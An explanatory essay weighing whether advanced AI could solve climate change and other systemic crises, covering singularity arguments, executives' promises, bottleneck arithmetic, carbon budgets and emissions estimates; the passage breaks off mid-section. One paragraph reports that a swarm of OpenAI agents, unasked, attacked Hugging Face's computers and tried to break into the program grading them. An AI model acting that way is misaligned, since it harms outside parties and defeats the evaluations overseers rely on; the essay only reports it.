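# Can Advanced AI Solve Global Crises, and Why Do Singularity Forecasts Assume a Stable Society?

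## What is claimed for advanced AI, and by whom?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do mental work, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or planning a route. The heads of several large AI companies expect machines to overtake people at most of this work, in some cases within a decade, and hope these machines will solve problems on which governments have made slow progress. Climate change is the usual example, often alongside pandemics and economic instability. The hope draws on an older idea that machines able to design machines could improve very quickly and make technical change impossible to foresee.

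Advanced AI can rescue society only if society holds together long enough to build it. AI research depends on chip factories, power stations, universities and investors, and a war or an economic collapse could stop any of them. Much of the writing on the subject omits this condition.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Journalists often use "superintelligence" more loosely. Goldman (2026), reporting on OpenAI for *Fortune*, describes it as the point at which AI systems can outperform the smartest humans, but does not specify by how much or at which tasks. This matters because a system that outperforms every mathematician at mathematics may be no better than anyone else at working out how to get a carbon tax through a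 parliament.

An intelligence explosion is the process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical change, driven by AI, becomes too fast to predict or control. A systemic crisis arises from many connected parts of society or nature, so no single repair ends it. For example, when banks fail because each has lent to the others, rescuing one of them does not fix the underlying problem.

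### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, set out the idea in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. His "ultraintelligent machine" is close to what people now call superintelligence. With its steps pulled apart, the argument runs:

1. Suppose that someone builds a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
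2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than any human designer can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same in their turn, and human intelligence falls far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

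The argument depends mostly on step 3. A machine that designs better than any human could presumably improve on its makers' work, but it does not follow that it could keep improving on its own, or that each improvement would be as large as the last. To use invented numbers, if every generation of machines is 50 percent more capable than the one before, ten generations multiply capability by about 58, and growth continues without limit. But if the first redesign adds 50 percent of the original capability and each later gain is half the one before, capability never quite doubles. Steps 1 and 2 are compatible with either pattern. Which one real AI research resembles is an empirical question, and Good had no data on it. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument with explicit premises, including that nothing gets in the way.

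Good's paper also opens with an early version of the rescue claim, that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought that one would probably exist by the end of the twentieth century, but none did. The five steps don't support the opening claim, because they concern only the design of machines. A further premise is needed to show that a machine superb at designing machines could lead to one that can lower the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or stop a run on a bank.

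### Three uses of the word "singularity"

Good did not speak of a singularity. Later writers did, and they meant different things by it.

For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the singularity is mainly about accelerating change. He argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that technical progress grows exponentially, so one can predict the date of the singularity by extending current trends, above all the falling price of computation. He put the date at 2045. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, emphasized unpredictability. He argued in a 1993 essay that once minds greater than human exist, the rules people use to foresee events stop working. Other writers use "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, a narrower claim about one feedback loop that implies no particular pattern of progress before the loop begins.

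Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew this three-way distinction in 2007 and pointed out that the strong versions contradict one another. If we can predict the 2040s from Kurzweil's curves, then Vinge is wrong about the limits of foresight.

The promises about global crises contain the same tension. Anyone who believes a superintelligence would be beyond human prediction has no basis for confidently predicting that it will repair the climate. Noah Gordon is hostile to most of these promises in *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Jacobin, 2026), but he concedes that people would struggle to foresee what a superintelligent system might achieve, much as a dog could not conceive of antibiotics, so a great breakthrough well before mid-century is not impossible. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but it supports very little planning.

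### What Altman, Hassabis and Huang have said

The best-known promise comes from Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning, the technique of training large networks of simple computing units on data, had brought humanity close to superintelligence. He wrote that it might arrive in "a few thousand days," a phrase Morris (2024) quoted in the headline *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*. The essay was published on 23 September 2024, and three thousand days from then falls in December 2032. Its most ambitious sentence, which Capital Brief quotes in full, lists "fixing the climate" alongside a space colony and the discovery of all of physics as "astounding triumphs" that Altman expected to "eventually become commonplace."

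He hedged that famous sentence. He wrote that the triumphs would come incrementally and "eventually," and he gave no year for fixing the climate. He also didn't give a method or make clear whether AI would do the fixing or people would do it with AI's help.

Altman promises economic abundance, which is different from stability, and he made shared prosperity depend on cheap computing power and a broad distribution of the benefits. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a 13-page paper OpenAI published in April 2026, argues that the world must rethink everything from the tax system to the length of the workday to prepare for superintelligence, Goldman reports. So OpenAI, at least, expects the technology to disrupt the economy before it solves any economic problems, and expects governments to act in advance.

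Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, made the earliest and broadest promise. In a conversation at Stanford, he recalled the plan he presented when pitching the company to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He said the investors were confused, but he and his colleagues meant it. In February 2026 he was still describing the mission in nearly the same words, according to Fortune (2026).

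Hassabis also has the best evidence of the three. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, a problem that had stood for fifty years, according to the introduction to a conversation between Hassabis and Manyika. It was a real scientific advance, and few people had expected it so soon. But laboratories had already measured many thousands of protein shapes, so the system had correct answers to learn from, and researchers could check its predictions against new measurements. "Everything else" includes many problems without known answers to learn from or check against. Hassabis is much more modest about the climate. According to Jacobin, he wonders whether AI might deliver a "perfect battery."

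The most recent claim comes from Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. In September 2026 he told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that there was no question people would be using "a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years. He added that the world had never been better prepared for the move to sustainable energy, and advised anyone who wanted to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI," as quoted in Jacobin. Huang predicted higher fossil fuel use around 2030 or 2031 but gave no date for a peak, although people often take his remark to mean that use will rise for four or five years and then fall.

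Infobae's *CEO de Nvidia, Jensen Huang, cree que la IA hará que usemos* (2026) reports more of his reasoning. Huang said that sustainable energy is too scarce to make a difference, so the world must unfortunately burn fossil fuels for the next few years, after which he hopes it can make the transition. He compared AI to surgery, in which the surgeon has to hurt the patient to save him. He complained that a preoccupation with climate change had left the United States with too little planned energy production. He also called AI the best opportunity to turn the corner, because it will eventually create more demand for clean energy.

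Huang expects data centers to need so much electricity that someone will build clean power stations to supply them, so this last step has nothing to do with superintelligence. Large orders can bring prices down, as they did for solar panels, and everyone gains from that. But a clean power station lowers emissions only when it displaces a dirty one. If its whole output goes to a new data center, emissions stay the same.

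All three men lead or have led organizations that gain when people expect much of AI. Huang's case is the clearest. Nvidia's data-center business brought in $89 billion of the company's $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), which also dates his resignation to 12 November. Such an interest is a reason to ask what would have to be true for a claim to hold, though it does not make the claim false.

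### Three claims that people run together

Behind these statements stand three claims of very different strength:

- **Help:** AI will make it easier to deal with the crisis.
- **Sufficiency:** AI will be enough to end the crisis.
- **Waiting:** AI is so likely to be enough that other action may wait, or emissions may rise, in the meantime.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that AI can help. A team of economists around Nicholas Stern at the London School of Economics, whom Jacobin cites as free of conflicts of interest, expects AI to improve weather forecasts and make solar and wind power more efficient and alternative proteins more competitive. The investor Reid Hoffman thinks it could assist the people building fusion power. Andrew Ng, a cofounder of the research group Google Brain, thinks it could improve the science of cooling the Earth with particles in the upper atmosphere. Dario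 Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, hopes for carbon removal, clean energy technology and lab-grown meat, though he has also written at length about what intelligence cannot speed up. Hassabis's battery is another example. Testing such claims requires only a comparison of results with and without the AI tool.

Altman's sentence about the climate, at least on its natural reading, is a claim that advanced AI would be enough to solve the problem. Hassabis's second step is a similar claim, though he offers it as a mission, which perhaps should not be held to the standard of a forecast. Evidence that AI would be enough has to cover every step. Someone must find the answer, test it, build it at scale, pay for it and get people to accept it, and the crisis continues if any step fails. AlphaFold is evidence about finding answers, and more successes like it would not show that anyone will pay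 for the power lines.

In these statements, neither man concludes that other efforts can stop, though Huang comes closest. He faulted the country for letting climate concerns hold back energy production, which is advice about priorities, even if his remark about fossil fuels could be read as a plain and regretful forecast. Oddly, he leans toward the conclusion of the waiting claim without asserting its premise. He called AI the best opportunity, but the best opportunity could still be a poor one, and Gordon describes him in Jacobin as agnostic about whether AI would stop climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has stated the bet on AI more bluntly.

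The waiting claim needs far more support than the other two. It requires a probability that AI will be enough, a date, and estimates of how much damage will build up before that date and how much of it AI could later undo. Someone can accept that AI will be enough and still reject waiting. An AI that ended global warming in 2090 would be enough, but it would come too late for anyone who had counted on it for 2050. The claim also requires some reason to think that acting now and building AI interfere with each other. If a country can insulate its houses and train its models in the same year, high hopes for the models don't justify delaying the insulation.

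### Why climate change, pandemics and economic instability appear together

The three crises form a natural group in that they all cross borders and are systemic in the sense given above. Their differences still matter, most of all for when help has to arrive. Hassabis's two-step plan suggests another reason to group them, since their differences would hardly matter if a shortage of intelligence were what held people back everywhere.

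Climate change comes from carbon dioxide building up in the atmosphere, roughly as water builds up in a tank with no drain, although oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit. If a hypothetical tank takes in 40 liters a year, halving the inflow still leaves the level rising by 20 liters a year. The level stops rising only when the inflow reaches zero, and it falls only if water is pumped out. Every year of delay therefore leaves more carbon dioxide for some later technology to remove, or for people to live with.

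A pandemic spreads fast because infections multiply. If 100 infections double every three days, there are about 100,000 after thirty days, and responding a week earlier would mean dealing with only a fifth as many. A delay of a few days therefore matters in a pandemic in a way that it does not for the climate. But an outbreak shrinks and dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, whereas the carbon dioxide already in the air would stay there for centuries after the last coal plant closed.

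An economy reacts to predictions about itself more than either of the others does. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors come to believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the storm, a forecast of a bank failure can cause the failure once people trust the forecaster, and more people will trust a more intelligent forecaster.

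## Which parts of a problem can greater intelligence speed up?

Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence first suits problems that are unsolved only because no one has been clever enough. A mathematician trying to prove a conjecture needs little more than an idea and a way to check it. An engineer who wants to know whether a new cement will survive thirty winters also needs either thirty winters of testing or a reliable substitute. Most large problems involve both kinds of work, and the effect of greater intelligence depends on how much of each they involve.

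In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei frames this in economic terms as a question about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. He gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots hardly helps once the planes have run out.

Amodei describes a system he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but it has no body and must act through computers, existing machines and people. This makes it closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

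### Amodei's five limiting factors

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A large project may therefore have a minimum duration that greater intelligence cannot reduce.

The second limit is missing data. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

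Some systems are also intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so better measurement extends forecasts surprisingly little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten days. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten more days.

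The last two limits are people and physics. Laws, habits and governments can hold back a technology that works, and Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples. Greater intelligence can't get around the speed of light or the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit.

On his account, only the physical laws are absolute limits. The other limits constrain intelligence at first, but it gradually gets around them, for instance by developing a test on cells in a dish to replace one on live animals. Optimists and skeptics differ mainly on how fast this happens.

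### Why Amodei still expects decades of progress in years

Despite these limits, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing or CRISPR gene editing. He thinks that if AI could make such discoveries ten times as often, most other advances in biology and medicine would follow.

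He gives several reasons to think that a lack of talent limits these discoveries more than laboratory time does. The same few researchers often make several of them. Many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR is part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small ones that few people believed in. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

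This is the best-developed argument in the essay, but the evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets a better laboratory and better students, which would also help them make a second. The CRISPR example relies on hindsight. Bacteria have many odd features, and someone in 1990 would have had to pick out that one or test a large number of them in the laboratory. A brilliant AI might have picked it out, but nobody knows how often it would also have picked features that led nowhere, each of which would have used up laboratory time.

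Amodei does not think AI could fit a century of biology into one year. He argues that experiments and new instruments take time, and that researchers need a certain number of iterations to learn what they cannot deduce.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the slow step that limits a whole process however fast the other steps become. Its effect is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the share of a project's time that goes on work AI can speed up, and let *s* be the number of times faster that work becomes. The remaining share, 1 − *r*, takes as long as before, and the accelerated share shrinks to *r*/*s*. So the whole project speeds up by a factor of

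1 / ((1 − *r*) + *r*/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

A hypothetical ten-year project consists of three years of thinking and seven of building, growing and waiting, so *r* is 0.3. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, those three years shrink to about eleven days and the project takes 7.03 years. The speed-up is 1/0.703, or about 1.42. Even infinitely fast thinking would raise it only to about 1.43.

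The same calculation for other shares, again purely as an illustration, gives these results:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI that works 100 times faster than people would have to take over tasks that now fill about 91 percent of a project's time to finish the project in a tenth of the time. It would have to take over every task to finish in a hundredth of the time. Even 91 percent would be hard to reach in a biology laboratory, where much of the time is spent waiting for things to grow.

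Amodei can reply that millions of AI copies could run far more of a field's projects at once. This would produce more results per year, but the first would not arrive any sooner. Suppose that a field runs ten projects at a time, each lasting ten years, and so finishes one a year. With a hundred projects it would eventually finish ten a year, but none of the extra results would arrive in the first decade. It would also need ten times as many benches and mice. So his timetable also requires individual projects to become much shorter. He allows about a year for an outstanding drug from start to finish, although his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) puts the typical passage through the regulators at seven to eight years.

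### Why unlimited intelligence can leave output bounded

Economists reach a similar result by asking how easily one input can replace another. Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other, as with planes and pilots. They are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other.

A standard formula covers both cases. Let *A* be the amount of intelligence at work, *P* the amount of physical capacity (laboratories, machines, hands) and *r* the weight of intelligence in the process. Output is then

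*Y* = (*r* × *A*^ρ + (1 − *r*) × *P*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how easily the inputs replace each other. If ρ is negative, they are complements in the strong sense that matters here. Raising a number to a negative power means dividing 1 by a positive power of it, so *A*^ρ gets smaller as *A* grows and approaches zero. What remains is (1 − *r*)^(1/ρ) × *P*, a fixed multiple of physical capacity. Intelligence can grow forever and output will never pass that ceiling.

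If ρ is −1 and *P* is 1, the formula becomes 1/((1 − *r*) + *r*/*A*), which is the bottleneck formula with *A* in place of *s*. If ρ is positive, output has no ceiling. With *r* at 0.3 as before, a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises output 1.42 times when ρ is −1 and 13.7 times when ρ is 0.5. A ten-thousandfold increase raises it 1.43 times when ρ is −1 and more than 900 times when ρ is 0.5.

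So the disagreement about what superintelligence could achieve is largely about ρ. Past data can't settle it, because nobody has yet seen intelligence become thousands of times more abundant than laboratories. ρ can also change. If robots learn to do bench work, AI can substitute for the manual labor it used to depend on. The ceiling also rises with *P*, so a society that keeps building laboratories and power stations keeps getting more from its AI, at roughly the pace it builds them.

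### What Amodei has revised since 2024

In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei used this kind of reasoning to play down the intelligence explosion. He thought AI would probably help build better AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would come to limit what smarter systems could do in the world.

Amodei now takes AI building AI much more seriously. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this loop had already started and might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because of this loop, and he called for companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes legal speed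 limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, although Amodei still considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

His medical forecast has changed less. In 2024 he thought that AI could cure most major diseases in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrived. In September he still estimated 5 to 10 years, but counted from the date of writing.

These views are compatible because AI research happens mostly on computers, where few steps have to wait for cells to grow, so AI could improve very quickly while medicine speeds up much less. If that is right, slowing AI down may also delay medical progress less than one would expect. In the illustration above, doubling the speed of thought from 100 to 200 times the human rate shortens the ten-year project by about five days.

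### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

The formulas represent intelligence as a single quantity that can rise. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, disputes this. The draft was written before peer review, so the published argument may differ.

The argument starts with the variety of animal minds. Bats and chimpanzees rely on very different abilities, so it makes little sense to rank them on one scale. Extra ability can even harm an animal if it uses too much energy or brings in more information than the animal can sort through. Calling a machine more intelligent therefore explains little unless we also know what it is better at and in which environments that would help.

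The draft then considers two kinds of superintelligence. The first has every possible mental ability to the highest degree. Nobody knows how to build it, and its calculations might take so long that its answer on the climate would come too late. The second has more modest abilities, suited to human problems and timescales. Its builders would have to choose those abilities, and they could not be sure of including the one that the solution required.

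Enthusiasts usually mention scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill, the abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists in his definition of superintelligence. According to the draft, these sound useful, but there is very little explanation of how more of them would end poverty or global warming. Ending either depends partly on getting vast numbers of people to cooperate. A solution that is effective, affordable and acceptable to everyone may not exist.

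The point about dimensions is correct but weakens Amodei's argument only a little. He concedes in a footnote that researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one thing, and he defines powerful AI by the tasks it can do, so he doesn't need a single scale. The complaint about missing explanations is stronger, but how strong depends on the field. In biology, Amodei explains that greater ability would lead to results by producing new tools faster. His one paragraph on the climate predicts that better technologies will make mitigation cheaper, but it contains nothing like his argument about CRISPR, so a reader can't tell whether a lack of ideas is holding those technologies back.

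The draft is weakest on what AI can do. It relies on criticism of AI systems published between 2019 and 2024, and argues that there is no good reason to assume that fluency with language will carry over into scientific creativity or other human abilities. Since then, systems descended from those language models have moved well beyond fluent text. By mid-2026 they were writing most of the code at major AI companies, according to Amodei. In January he had reported that they were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, three years after they had struggled with elementary school arithmetic. He has a commercial interest in promoting such systems, but the change is too large for that to explain it.

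A computer can check much of the work in both code and mathematics, so developers can train a system on millions of attempts marked right or wrong. They have no such supply of marked answers for wisdom and social skill, so the draft's case for doubting AI's abilities in those areas is stronger than its case for doubting AI in general.

Its warning that AI systems behave in ways their designers did not intend has held up well. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked them to attack those targets, which were unrelated to their task, and they also tried to break into the program that was grading them.

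### Evidence from mathematics and an enzyme

Intelligence should meet the fewest bottlenecks in mathematics, which needs no cell cultures or particle accelerators. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Even a large set of such proofs takes little human time to verify, although someone still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one mathematicians care about.

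Many of the results have not yet been verified, and OpenAI has said that those without formal proofs may contain errors. For these, the bottleneck is now checking proofs rather than finding them. If a specialist hypothetically needed a month per manuscript, one person would take about sixty years to read all 722. AI may also take over much of the checking, probably in mathematics first. The example is good evidence that AI can find answers very quickly when no physical work is needed, but it has little bearing on fields that depend on such work.

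The evidence from biology is less clear. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, a set of proteins that drive a chemical reaction in living things. A research group in Copenhagen objected that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. The dispute is mainly about credit, but if the group is right, years of laboratory work came before Claude's contribution. If Claude then did in a few days what would have taken the researchers another year, the whole discovery took about four years instead of five, a speed-up of 1.25 times. We can't tell from this case whether an AI that directed the experiments from the start could have shortened the four years.

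### Could AI shorten the slow steps too?

Optimists reply that the calculation is wrong to treat the slow share as fixed. Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that plans experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He complains that people instead picture AI in biology as a tool for analyzing data that others have collected. A virtual biologist would work on the 30 percent of the project that consists of thought and also on the other 70 percent.

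Robots, simulation and better experiments would save time in different ways. A robot can work all night, make fewer mistakes and end the wait for a free technician, but it can't make cells divide faster. An accurate simulation can remove the need to grow the cells. Amodei suggests that AI could soon predict whether a compound is toxic, which would spare researchers from testing it on several species of animals. Researchers learn more from a well-designed experiment, so they need fewer rounds.

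The gains could be large. In the invented ten-year project, four of the seven slow years might go on handling, queues and repeated attempts, and three on growth that nobody can hurry. Even infinitely fast thinking would save only about three years if the laboratory stayed the same. If robots also cut the four years to five months, the project would take less than three and a half years, nearly three times as fast as the original. If simulation then replaced half of the growing time, it would take less than two.

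Researchers must compare a simulation with real experiments before they can trust it, and simulations are least reliable where researchers have done the fewest experiments. AlphaFold had laboratory measurements to learn from, but no comparable record exists for the effects of a new class of drug over twenty years. Compiling one would require the slow experiments that the simulation was supposed to replace.

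An optimist can say of any bottleneck that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it, and no one can prove otherwise. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. That seems right for the most general version of the dispute, but the claim that AI will shorten a given field's slow steps within the next few years can be tested.

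A fall in the time from an idea to a confirmed result, measured across all the projects a laboratory started and not only the successes, would be evidence that AI is replacing physical work. A larger number of drug candidates or proposed materials would not be enough, because AI could generate them faster while laboratory work stayed slow. Researchers could also publish a simulation's predictions before doing the experiments, choose cases unlike those in its training data, and see how often it was right. As AI makes thinking cheaper, the share of research budgets going to equipment, materials and laboratory staff should grow if thought and physical work are complements, and fall if AI is replacing physical work.

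For the slowest processes, a success might take decades to confirm. Amodei expects that AI could double the human lifespan within his 5-to-10-year forecast period, but he adds in a footnote that nobody may know by the end of that period that it has happened.

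## Could AI stop climate change?

To stop climate change on its own, AI would have to bring the world's net emissions close to zero, because carbon dioxide (CO2) builds up in the air. The best-known estimates are that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 2 to 10 percent by 2035, assuming that companies and governments use the tools widely. Hopes for larger cuts depend on inventions that nobody has made yet, and those inventions would still have to replace existing machinery.

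### Why warming follows cumulative emissions

Global warming depends mostly on how much CO2 people have emitted in total, and very little on when they emitted it. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But as emissions mount, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. The two effects roughly cancel, so every tonne emitted adds about the same amount of warming.

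Scientists can therefore calculate a carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming below a given level. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, 2026) put the budgets for an even chance at 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The relationship between emissions and warming is nearly a straight line across these figures, because the 355 billion tonnes between 1.5°C and 1.7°C and the 530 billion between 1.7°C and 2°C both work out to about 1,770 billion tonnes per degree.

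The latest carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes of CO2, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The project, a network of scientists who count the world's emissions every year, expects emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, so the budget would last less than four years at that rate. Indicators of Global Climate Change's *Summary of Key Findings* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes, but counts from the start of 2026. Subtracting a year's emissions to make the two comparable leaves about 90 billion. The estimates differ by about 60 billion tonnes, which corresponds to only about 0.03°C of warming.

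The budget is also smaller for a higher chance of staying below 1.5°C. For an 83 percent chance, 30 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026, and Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) projected that the world would use them up within the year.

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by about 0.27°C a decade, so Indicators of Global Climate Change projects that it will pass 1.5°C around 2030 if emissions stay at current levels. November 2026 was the first month on record in which global temperatures reached 2°C above pre-industrial levels, according to Carbon Brief's *DeBriefed 4 December 2026* (2026). That month fell during a strong El Niño, a natural cycle that temporarily warms the planet, whereas the carbon budgets concern long-term human-caused warming.

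Altman's three thousand days end in December 2032, after the 1.5°C budget would run out. The 2°C budget would last about another 24 years at the current rate, so an AI that arrived in the 2030s could still make a large difference to staying within it.

### Why existing machinery sets the pace

A new invention usually spreads through new purchases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cars last 16 years and AI designs an electric car so good that nobody buys any other kind from tomorrow. After eight years, half the cars on the road would still burn gasoline. By the time the last of them was replaced, the old cars would have emitted as much as the full fleet does in eight years of normal use. For power stations that last 40 years, the same calculation gives 20 years of emissions. Warming depends on total emissions over time, so these emissions would add to it however good the invention was.

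The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, estimated in 2022 that existing fossil fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of CO2 if it ran as usual until the end of its life. Even if it has emitted half of that since, the rest is more than twice the remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C.

Cheaper clean power makes owners more likely to close coal plants early. But an owner who has already paid for a plant will compare the full cost of new clean power with only the cost of coal and upkeep. Clean power therefore has to reach a much lower price to replace an existing plant than to prevent a new one. Someone also has to build the replacement and the power lines.

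The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) describes the energy transition as a challenge of speed and delivery more than of technology. In many regions most new infrastructure is already clean, so the hard part is now phasing out existing fossil fuel infrastructure, above all coal power in Asia. That description fits electricity and cars better than steel, aviation and shipping, where better technology would help most because clean methods still need carbon prices or other support to compete.

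Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues expect rising energy demand to add 2.59 billion tonnes to annual emissions between 2025 and 2028, with solar, wind and electric vehicles offsetting 64 percent of the increase, according to Alto Adige's *I prezzi del petrolio più alti stanno facendo calare le emissioni* (2026). Fossil emissions fell by about 0.4 percent in 2026, largely because the Iran conflict and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil use, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Emissions from fires and damaged forests more than made up for that drop, and total emissions reached a record.

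### How much could AI cut by 2035?

The most familiar estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications, such as software that tunes factory equipment, plans transport or controls heating, could cut CO2 emissions by up to about 1.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. This is about 5 percent of emissions from energy, but only about 2.5 percent of all greenhouse gas emissions, which also include methane and the effects of farming and deforestation. News reports often omit this distinction. The News International's *Is AI really fighting climate change?*, for example, gives the 5 percent figure as a share of global emissions.

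The IEA's figure is an estimate of what could happen under the right conditions, not a forecast. The agency saw no momentum that would guarantee such wide adoption.

*Green and intelligent*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Stern and colleagues in *npj Climate Action*, gives a higher estimate than the IEA. It estimates that AI could improve low-carbon alternatives in electricity, meat and dairy, and passenger vehicles and speed their adoption, cutting emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year by 2035. Much of the difference comes from what the two estimates include. Software that makes a boiler more efficient cuts its fuel use by a few percent, while replacing a beef burger with a plant-based one removes most of the burger's emissions. The higher estimate therefore depends more on assumptions about what consumers will choose.

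Greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall 45 percent below their 2025 level by 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by the end of the century, according to a United Nations report summarized in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). National plans, fully carried out, would cut emissions by at most 15 percent. With emissions of roughly 57 billion tonnes a year, the shortfall is about 17 billion tonnes. The AI savings the IEA estimates would cover a twelfth of it, and Stern's estimate would cover between a fifth and a third. These shares overstate how much AI would close the gap, because some of the savings would only help countries carry out their existing plans.

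Both estimates are also subject to the rebound effect, the extra use of energy or goods that follows when efficiency or growth makes them cheaper. In a made-up example, AI cuts the fuel a truck needs per kilometer by 20 percent, but cheaper haulage leads companies to ship goods 10 percent farther, so the fuel saving is only 12 percent. The IEA acknowledged the problem but thought the benefits would still far outweigh the emissions from AI's own electricity use. Its comparison leaves out any growth that AI brings to the rest of the economy, which could have a larger effect.

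### AI's own electricity use and emissions

Data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and their use had grown four times as fast as overall consumption since 2017. The International Energy Agency expects data-center use to double by 2030. AI accounted for perhaps 15 percent of the data-center total, a figure the agency calls highly uncertain. The researcher Alex de Vries-Gao puts the share at 11 to 20 percent and estimates AI's emissions in 2025 at between 32.6 and 79.7 million tonnes of CO2. Joshi (2026) collects these figures in *The AI Climate Hoax* and points out that large technology companies don't publish their own totals for AI.

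Even the top of that range is less than 0.2 percent of the world's CO2 emissions. So AI's electricity use is not yet a major cause of warming, and savings on the scale the IEA describes would be many times larger than the emissions from it. The main concern is growth. Utilities in the United States have cited demand from data centers as a reason to keep coal plants open, and some AI companies are installing gas generators on site. A gas plant built for a data center in 2026 can keep running through several generations of chips.

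### What the audit of 154 climate claims found

Joshi asked whether the promised benefits come from the same kind of AI that is driving this growth. He collected every claim that some use of AI reduces emissions from eight prominent sources (two chapters of the IEA report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, four Microsoft publications and Google's 2025 environmental report). For each one, he recorded the type of AI and the evidence given.

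Of the 154 claims, 36 percent cited no source, 29 percent cited corporate publications and 26 percent cited published academic research. The remaining 8 percent or so cited news media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers.

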